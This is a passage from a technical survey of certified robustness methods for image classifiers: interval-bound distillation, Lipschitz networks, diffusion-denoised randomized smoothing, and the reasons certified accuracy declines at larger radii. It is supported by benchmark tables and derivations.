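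where KL is the divergence that TRADES also uses. In each update, PGD attacks the student to find x′. The fixed teacher looks only at the clean image, and the student tries to give the same probabilities on the attacked one. The IBP term is the student's alone.

The teacher gives the logits a finite target. If it assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the distillation loss is lowest when the student's logits for those classes differ by log 8, or 2.08. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows, however large it gets. Melis and colleagues suggest that finite targets make the loss smoother. Finite targets may also discourage large weights, which would widen IBP's intervals.

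The following table compares AD-CERT with Mao and colleagues' CTBench baselines on CIFAR-10. All the networks have the same seven-layer design. "Attacked" means AutoAttack for AD-CERT and the adversarially trained PGD network, and PGD combined with a verifier's search for counterexamples for the others:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
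|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
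| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, AD-CERT's attacked and certified accuracies differ by less than a point, so a better verifier could barely raise certified accuracy. The accuracy is lost in training. AD-CERT's teacher at this perturbation size had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, and training the student to be certifiable left its clean accuracy almost 20 points below the teacher's.

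AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP is 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 at 8/255. The two sets of results come from different verifiers, which could account for some of the lead. In Melis and colleagues' own runs with three random seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but MTL-IBP's standard deviation was 0.90. Giving the teacher the attacked image instead of the clean one lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy by a similar amount, 0.8 points.

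Another distillation method, De Palma's CC-DIST, copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats it by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. They ran CC-DIST with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified 59.80% of images. De Palma's published figure is 64.60%, only half a point below AD-CERT, with a higher clean accuracy of 81.55%.

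### How much progress is tuning?

Mao and colleagues raised plain IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from the published 52.85% to 55.99% by using better training settings and correcting the treatment of batch normalisation. That gain is several times AD-CERT's lead.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched each method's settings automatically, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. They kept every setting for which no other had both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP remained ahead at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods they tested, including plain IBP, produced some of the settings they kept, and the differences were small. They conclude that progress at this perturbation size has stalled.

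Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they used held-out training images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Leads of half a point, like AD-CERT's, deserve little weight until someone repeats the comparison with settings chosen on held-out images.

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. It certifies 40.39% of images, about 4.5 points more than AD-CERT, but only 56.94% at 2/255. SortNet is a Lipschitz network because it computes L∞ distances instead of weighted sums, which limits how fast its outputs can change. Most Lipschitz networks use the L2 norm instead.

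### The radius of a Lipschitz network

Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the network's whole list of logits. If the input moves by δ, the logits then move by at most L‖δ‖ in L2 length. Suppose the top two logits differ by a gap m. To change the prediction, an attacker must first close that gap. The shortest change that does so lowers the top logit by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, and its length is

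√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

The input must therefore move by at least

R = m / (√2 · L)

With logits of 1.2 and 0.5 and L = 1, the gap m is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.49. If both the inputs and logits use the L∞ norm, the smallest logit change that closes the gap has size m/2, so the radius is m/(2L).

Multiplying all the logits by ten does not increase the certified radius, because L grows tenfold too. A large gap is weak evidence of robustness when L is unknown or large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows this for one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, which vanished within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

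### Keeping every layer at 1

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, as they do for HyCAS's blocks, so designers usually keep each layer's constant at or below 1. For a linear layer, this means a spectral norm of at most 1.

The limit alone is not enough for a useful network. If each of 20 layers shrinks the differences between classes by 10%, only 12% of them remain at the output. Orthogonal matrices avoid this, since they rotate or reflect the input without changing any length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

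- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights towards an orthogonal matrix. It never quite gets them there, so the constant can exceed 1.
- A formula turns unconstrained parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix, for example W = exp(θ − θᵀ). In the two-by-two case, this is a rotation by the difference between the two off-diagonal parameters, and no choice of them can stretch anything.
- The optimiser itself moves only among orthogonal matrices. It removes the part of each gradient that would break the constraint and then updates by rotation.

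The ReLU activation function maps both (−3, 1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1), discarding a difference that later layers might use. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs and loses only their original order.

Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

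### Training the gap

With L fixed, the network can enlarge its certified radii only by widening the gap between the logits. Ordinary cross-entropy does too little to widen this gap once the right class is ahead. A common remedy is to subtract √2 · L · ε from the true class's logit before computing the loss, where ε is the desired radius.

For ε = 0.5 and L = 1, the amount subtracted from the correct class's logit is 0.71. Logits of 1.2 for the correct class and 0.5 for the other become 0.49 and 0.5, so the loss treats a correct prediction as a near tie. This is appropriate because the prediction's certified radius of 0.49 is just short of the 0.5 target.

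One variant, the EMMA loss, adjusts the subtraction according to which class is the closest competing class. Another, from the 2025 network BRONet, reduces the push on images that already exceed the target, so that the network can use its limited gap on others. MACER's hinge loss does much the same for smoothed classifiers.

### LipNeXt and ImageNet

Lipschitz networks were small for a long time because keeping their matrices orthogonal took so much computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced that computation enough to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

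LipNeXt updates its weights by rotation. An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, but the updates in large networks are so small that the first few terms of its series are usually enough. The leftover errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

It also uses no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels, shifts some of them by one pixel up, down, left or right, and rotates them back. Shifting only moves numbers around, so it preserves the length of every vector. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because neighbouring pixels could no longer interact.

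These are the CIFAR-10 results in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The usual radii in this literature are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in L2, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
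| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training images helped more than LipNeXt's new architecture. At radius 0.42, synthetic images added 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy, while LipNeXt leads BRONet by about one point with or without those images. The older AOL has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at that radius when neither uses extra data, but its clean accuracy is 13 points lower.

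Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of two radii. At a radius of 0.14, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet certified 40.7% at the same radius with 86 million parameters and synthetic images. At a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The earlier network it was compared with certified 14.2% but had only 51 million parameters.

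Widening the network helped more than deepening it. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making another version four times as deep raised its certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### Errors in the certifier

A certificate proved for exact values can fail when software approximates them. Many programs estimate a layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 20 layers inflates the radius by 22%. Other algorithms approach the norm from above, so the radius is still valid if they stop early.

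Brau and colleagues cite a formal analysis by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. The code certified one demonstration network on 98.42% of MNIST images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout training. LipNeXt's certificates may still be correct, but they need an error bound that covers the rounding.

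### Compared with smoothing

| | Randomized smoothing | Interval bounds | Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Up to a 0.1% chance of error per input, in the usual setting | No chance involved | No chance involved |
| Usual norm | L2 | L∞ | L2 |
| Work per image | 100,000 passes | About two passes, or up to 1,000 seconds with a complete verifier | One pass |
| Networks | Any size and design | Usually seven layers | Constrained layers, up to two billion parameters |

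The complete verifier accounts for most of the computing time of interval methods. Checking AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 took about three days at 2/255 and ten hours at 8/255, on part of one graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 comparisons unchanged.

Lipschitz networks are fast enough for live video. Massena and colleagues built one for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It certifies street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times as fast as smoothing.

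Smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy at larger L2 radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019, and its clean accuracy is also lower. On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS certifies 50.5% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt without extra data certifies 43.3% at a smaller radius of 0.42, although LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 23 points higher.

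Against L∞ attacks, interval bounds do better than L2 certificates. An L2 radius of 0.42 on a CIFAR-10 image covers every L∞ perturbation up to 0.42/√3072, or about 1.9/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that L2 radius with synthetic data, while AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at the slightly larger L∞ radius of 2/255 without synthetic data.

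## Certificates built on learned densities

Randomized smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises very noisy images, and most of the methods so far train one for the purpose. Alternatively, a model of the data's density can remove most of the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The denoising formula connects energy-based models to certified radii.

### Tweedie's formula

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns a clean value x into y. The estimate of x with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the clean values that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Tweedie's formula gives this estimate as

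x̂ = y − σ² · φ′(y)

where φ(y) = −log f(y) is the energy of the noisy data, f is their density, and φ′ is the slope of φ. The best guess is therefore the noisy value moved one step down the energy, with a step size of σ².

To derive the formula, write g for the bell curve of the noise. The density f(y) is the average of g(y − x) over all clean values x. The slope of g(y − x) as y changes is g(y − x) · (x − y)/σ², so

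f′(y) = average over x of [ g(y − x) · (x − y)/σ² ]

Dividing both sides by f(y) turns the factors g(y − x) into weights for how probable each x is, given y. The left side is then −φ′(y) and the right side is (x̂ − y)/σ². Rearranging this equation gives the formula.

If clean values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 gives noisy values y with variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Their energy is y²/2.5 plus a constant, with slope y/1.25. At y = 1.5 the slope is 1.2, so the step is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 and the estimate of the clean value is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. For these distributions, the formula always multiplies y by 0.8.

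For images, the gradient of the energy replaces the slope. JEM's test-time refinement also moves an image toward lower energy, but its step size does not depend on the amount of noise.

The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The noise goes into the input first, and everything after that is part of the base classifier. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false.

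### A smoothed energy on MNIST

Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, built such a classifier with an explicit energy φ. One network learns φ for noisy digits, and the gradient of φ gives the denoised image. The energy is easier to learn for noisy data than for clean data because the network can train on denoising, without the constant Z or samples from SGLD.

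They prove that denoising can give a linear classifier a larger radius than its distance from the decision boundary. With Gaussian data, though, the radius grows on only one side of the boundary. If the boundary in the example above is at 0.4, a denoiser that multiplies every value by 0.8 moves the smoothed classifier's boundary to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The radius at x = 0 grows from 0.4 to 0.5, but the radius at x = 1.5 shrinks from 1.1 to 1.0, and values between 0.4 and 0.5 change class.

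Real digits gain much more, probably because much of the noise points in directions in which digits hardly vary. A denoiser can remove that part without shrinking the differences between digits. Saremi and Srivastava tested a linear classifier with 92.18% clean accuracy, then trained a neural network on denoised images with SmoothAdv's kind of attack. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of ABS, a defence without certificates that classifies digits with generative models:

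| L2 radius | Linear, certified | Linear with denoising, certified | Network with denoising, certified | ABS, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 77% | 95% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 56% | 81% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 28% | 57% | 67% |

Up to a radius of 1.5, the lead over ABS is at least as large as reported, because the network's figures are lower bounds and those for ABS are upper bounds.

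Saremi and Srivastava were less confident about larger images. With a million pixel values, the noise has a length of about 1,000σ, while the certified radius stays near 4σ at best. More dimensions also give the noise more directions that lead away from the data. They expected denoising to help more in higher dimensions, but called their argument far from rigorous. They also proposed following the single denoising step with many Langevin steps on a less blurred energy, which would multiply the computation for every noisy copy.

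### An off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide the denoisers this approach requires. Such a model predicts the noise in an image, and subtracting σ times the prediction from the image gives Tweedie's estimate, so the network has learned the energy's gradient without computing the energy. In the Gaussian example, the predicted noise is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

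Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. For each noisy copy, their method works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Find the diffusion timestep with the same ratio of noise to image, and rescale the noisy image to match.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
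4. Label the estimate with the ordinary classifier.

The votes then go through Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure. On ImageNet, with a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on its own, 10,000 noisy copies per image gave these results:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 82.8% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 77.1% | 44.6% |
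| 1.5 | 38.1% | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 60.0% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 60.0% | 23.4% |

The paper claims the best results up to a radius of 2.0, but its comparison supports this only up to 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy was 76.7%, 63.0%, 45.3% and 32.1% at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures by two to four percentage points.

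Carlini and colleagues attribute the weak results at large radii to hallucination, in which the denoiser may fill in features of another class when given a very noisy image. Running the full random diffusion process produced sharper images than a single step but made hallucination worse, because the added detail often didn't belong to the original. A deterministic process with 35 passes avoided the problem. At σ = 1.0, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

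Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 72.3% of images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, but only 60.1% of those cleaned by a model trained on that noise level alone.

Certification is slow. The CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies per second, so the 100,000 copies for one image take about two minutes. For ImageNet, the paper gives 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. That is probably the time for a whole batch, in which case certifying one image takes about eight minutes.

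### Improvements since 2022

Most later work adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. Jang and Kim (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, used the classifier's confidence to identify hallucinated images and fine-tuned the classifier selectively. They reported the best results among denoised smoothing methods at every radius.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* uses adversarial training in which an attack alters the noise added to each training image to make the denoised result harder to classify.

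Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, dropped the separate denoiser. They first train a network to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to different images. They then fine-tune it with labels to produce a classifier that classifies each noisy image in one pass.

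These are the ImageNet results of the two 2025 methods, with each paper's own re-run of Carlini and colleagues' method:

| Method | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, original figures | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| The same method, re-run by Lei and colleagues | 500 | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
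| The same method, fine-tuned and re-run in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 100 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Lei and colleagues' re-run used a smaller classifier with 81.35% accuracy and scored ten points below the original at a radius of 0.5. Much of the 14-point lead from 2022 therefore probably came from the original's strong classifier. Their deeper network beats the original figures only at radii of 1.5 and above. The speed gain is clearer. Their standard network certifies an image in 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies, while the re-run took almost four minutes.

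The adversarially trained classifier has the highest figures, but with only 100 test images each one could be off by about nine points.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, certify a denoising process that uses the input repeatedly. The process starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps, pulling the emerging image towards the real input as it goes. Each pull makes the result depend a little more on the input. They measure this dependence with tools from differential privacy and stop pulling once the total reaches that of a single noisy copy of the input at level σ, so the usual radius formula applies.

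On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.5, the method certified the correct label at a radius of zero for 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for Carlini and colleagues' method. At σ = 1.0 it did slightly worse than theirs. DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises in several steps and takes a vote over repeated runs, reached 45.6% at σ = 1.5, which is three images fewer than the new method.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that diffusion methods still had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet. The paper's own method beat every non-diffusion method in the comparison and ran 9 to 12 times as fast as the diffusion pipelines. None of these improvements removes the small chance of a false certificate, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical.

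### Classifying with a diffusion model's likelihoods

A diffusion model that takes a class label as input can do without a separate classifier. It adds noise to the image, tries to reconstruct the original once for each label, and picks the label with the smallest error. The logit for class y is

z_y = −(1/DT) · Σ_t w_t · average of ‖h(x_t, y) − x‖²

where x_t is the image at noise level t, h is the reconstruction, w_t is a weight, D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of noise levels. Apart from scale and a constant, the sum is a lower bound on log p(x | y). The weighted error thus plays the part of JEM's joint energy, although the model learned it by denoising.

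Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved a radius for this classifier. Expanding the square gives

‖h − x‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 h·x

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The other terms involve averages of h over Gaussian noise. Because the noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap and h stays between 0 and 1, these averages can change only slowly, even if the network's output changes sharply. The classifier therefore has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the number of pixels.

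The resulting radius is at most 0.39 times the gap between the top two class probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is at most 0.31. The average radius was only 0.156, because the proof assumes the probabilities change at the maximum rate along the entire perturbation.

To certify larger radii, Chen and colleagues put the classifier inside randomized smoothing, which requires it to judge how likely a *noisy* image is under each class. They built two versions:

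- **EPNDC** derives a likelihood bound for the noisy image directly. It compares the expected next, slightly less noisy image with the model's prediction for each class.
- **APNDC** first denoises the image once, then measures how well each class's reconstructions from noisier copies match the result. This approximates an average over many EPNDC classifiers for one extra pass.

The approximations don't weaken the certificate, which holds for any base classifier. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

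| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| APNDC | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

APNDC achieved this without extra training data and with a tenth of the usual number of noisy copies, though on only 512 test images. EPNDC was much weaker at larger radii, certifying 35.7% at 0.75. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, APNDC certified 38.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Carlini and colleagues' method had no clear lead over specially trained networks there, since it used a small classifier and no extra data.

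Certification takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, one CIFAR-10 image needs 100 million passes. The paper gives a figure of one billion, which doesn't match its own formula. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Chen and colleagues quickly discard unlikely classes and examine only the rest closely.

### Purification without a proof

Many defences clean the input with a diffusion model but give no proof of robustness. The best known is DiffPure (2022), which adds noise to the input, runs the diffusion process in reverse to get a clean image, and classifies the result. It does not count votes over many noisy copies, so it has no p_A from which to compute a radius. The only evidence for its robustness is its accuracy under attack.

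DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Computing the attacker's gradients through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations approximated them. *NADD* (2026) cites evidence that one such approximation, the adjoint method, can overstate robust accuracy.

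BPDA, an approximation that needs less compute, calculates gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the approximation works against blurring or JPEG compression but much less well against diffusion, which changes even clean images considerably.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) analysed these evaluations and recommended a more reliable procedure. *ADBM* (2024) then attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, averaging over many random runs and recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41.0% and 45.8%, depending on the sampler and the number of steps.

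*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters. A diffusion purifier kept 69% accuracy under an attack that used a substitute network for the gradients. PGD with 100 steps cut the accuracy from 70.7% to about 19.9%, although the test covered only 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two large GPUs.

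## Why certified accuracy falls at larger radii

Every certification method covered so far certifies fewer images as the radius grows. Some decline is inevitable, because a proof that covers a large radius also covers every smaller one. But the decline is steep, which may be because the proof is loose and fails on predictions that no attack could change, or because the classifier is vulnerable at that distance. A tighter proof would help only in the first case.

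### Separating loose proofs from vulnerable classifiers

To tell the two apart, one can run an attack and a verifier on the same network, with the same norm and perturbation size. Each test image then falls into one of four groups. The network misclassifies it without any attack, the attack changes its label, the verifier proves it safe, or neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds. A tighter proof could help only with the last group, and a stronger attack might shrink that group too. These shares follow from Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results:

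| Training and L∞ size | Misclassified when clean | Fooled by the attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 8/255 | 51.5% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 21.3% | 42.8% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 64.4% |

A perfect verifier would add at most 0.2 points to the IBP network's certified accuracy, so the low score is due to the network itself rather than a loose verifier. The PGD network could be just as robust, since both networks have about 36% accuracy under attack, but the verifier can certify almost none of that accuracy.

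IBP training thus makes the proof work, but the network loses 30 points of clean accuracy compared with PGD training. Certification may not require all of that loss. Kaulen and colleagues point out that these settings often favoured certified accuracy even when clean accuracy fell markedly. On MNIST at 0.3, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is only 0.7 points below the PGD network's, and it certifies 93.90% of images, slightly more than the 93.83% that the PGD network classifies correctly under attack.

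### The price of noise

In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ affects both the radius and the accuracy. Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise at three levels:

| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| 0.75 | 32.4% | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
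| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Largest certifiable radius | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 quadruples the largest certifiable radius but lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 30 points. More noise also reduces the share of the vote needed to certify a given radius. For a radius of 0.75, that share is 99.87% at σ = 0.25, 93.3% at 0.5 and 77.3% at 1.0. Even with the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy falls from 81.3% to 6.0% by a radius of 2.0.

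The ceiling explains only the sudden drops to zero. At σ = 0.25, nearly a third of the images have a certified radius of at least 0.75, and many of them would probably get a larger one with more samples. At σ = 1.0, however, certified accuracy falls to 6.0% at a radius of 2.0, about half the ceiling, because few images get the 97.7% of the vote required for that radius.

### How loose is the smoothing radius?

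Part of the loss at radius 0 comes from the proof. The usual two-class formula certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the vote, even if every other class is far behind. With 45% for the top class, 20% for the runner-up and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

The full formula needs confidence bounds for several classes, with a total permitted error of 0.1%. Splitting that error among ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each bound very conservative. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) merges the unlikely classes into one group, which usually leaves only three to five bounds to compute.

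The certified radius can also be smaller than necessary because the smoothing proof allows for a worst-case base classifier, one that switches abruptly from one label to another at a flat boundary. If a network's class probabilities change gradually, its average probabilities change more slowly than the proof assumes. Delattre and colleagues estimated how fast the network's outputs change near each image and used these estimates to calculate larger radii. The resulting accuracy was closer to accuracy under PGD.

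These larger radii are not certificates because the estimates come from a gradient search, which can miss the steepest point and make the radius too large. The attack also didn't target the smoothed classifier directly, and Delattre and colleagues expect that doing so would lower the accuracy under attack. Their correction shrinks when the top class has nearly all the vote or the noise is strong. Large radii require these conditions, so this kind of looseness probably explains little of the decline at large radii.

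### Class regions that shrink

Noise also changes the smoothed classifier's decision boundary. At a flat boundary, half the noisy copies land on each side, so the boundary stays where it is. At a curved boundary, more copies land outside the curve, so the majority vote moves the boundary inward. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that any class region that fits inside a ball shrinks once σ is large enough, and vanishes if σ keeps growing.

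This happens at smaller σ in higher dimensions. Noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. Once that length exceeds the radius of a ball-shaped region, most noisy copies of even its central point land outside. With two classes, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Cone-shaped regions, which extend to infinity, don't vanish, but their tips retreat by a distance proportional to σ. On CIFAR-10, the proof covers every cone whose sides are less than 83.2° from its axis, including some that are almost flat.

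With pixel values between 0 and 1, all possible CIFAR-10 images fit in a ball of radius √3072/2, or about 27.7. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, a class region confined to that ball can't be certified at all once σ exceeds about 0.71. Smoothed classifiers certify images at σ = 1.0, so their class regions must extend far beyond the range of real images.

Training on noisy images helps to extend them. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise at σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 0% on more than three-quarters of the classes and 98% on one. Training with noise made the classes more equal, but large differences remained:

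| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 |

Among correctly classified images, the average radius grew from 0.34 to 1.80. The overall average fell beyond σ = 0.5 because more images were misclassified, and each of these counted as a radius of zero. Training on more noisy copies of each image didn't solve the problem. At σ = 0.5, ten copies raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51%, but fifty lowered it to 0%.

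The theorems describe balls and cones, and Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the shape of any real class region. Cats, which did worst at σ = 1.0, may be harder to recognise in heavy noise. Whatever the cause, the smoothed classifier gives these images the wrong label, so a tighter proof would not certify them as correct.

### A different noise level for each image

Letting σ depend on the image could help if some images tolerate heavy noise and others don't, but Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed why this makes robustness hard to certify. At σ = 0.5, nearly all the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length within about 1 of 27.7, so the noisy copies form a thin shell around the image. If an attacker moves the image slightly, to a point where σ is 0.47, the noise has a length of about 26 and the two shells hardly overlap. A base classifier could therefore label the outer shell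 "cat" and the inner one "dog".

If the top class has 99.9% of the vote, this kind of proof fails for any perturbation, however small, when the noise level at the attacked point is below 95.3% of the original on CIFAR-10 or 99.4% on ImageNet. To certify a useful radius, the two noise levels must be even closer.

Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method within these limits. Its noise level rises with the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, but by only 1% or 2% per unit of L2 distance. Compared with constant noise, it certified more images at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 and generally fewer at 0.5. Clean accuracy and the differences between classes hardly changed.

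They also found that several earlier methods, which chose the best σ separately for each test image, had no valid guarantee. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) likewise states that the original and attacked images must go through the same smoothed classifier with the same noise. A system that receives only the attacked image can't know which noise level the method would have chosen for the original.

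Dual Randomized Smoothing, the two-network method from 2025, avoids the problem by also certifying its choice of noise level. Sun and colleagues have had its proofs formalised in Lean, a proof-checking program. They emphasise the gains over earlier methods that adapt the noise, but their ImageNet results also allow a comparison with fixed noise:

| L2 radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | σ chosen for each image |
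|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
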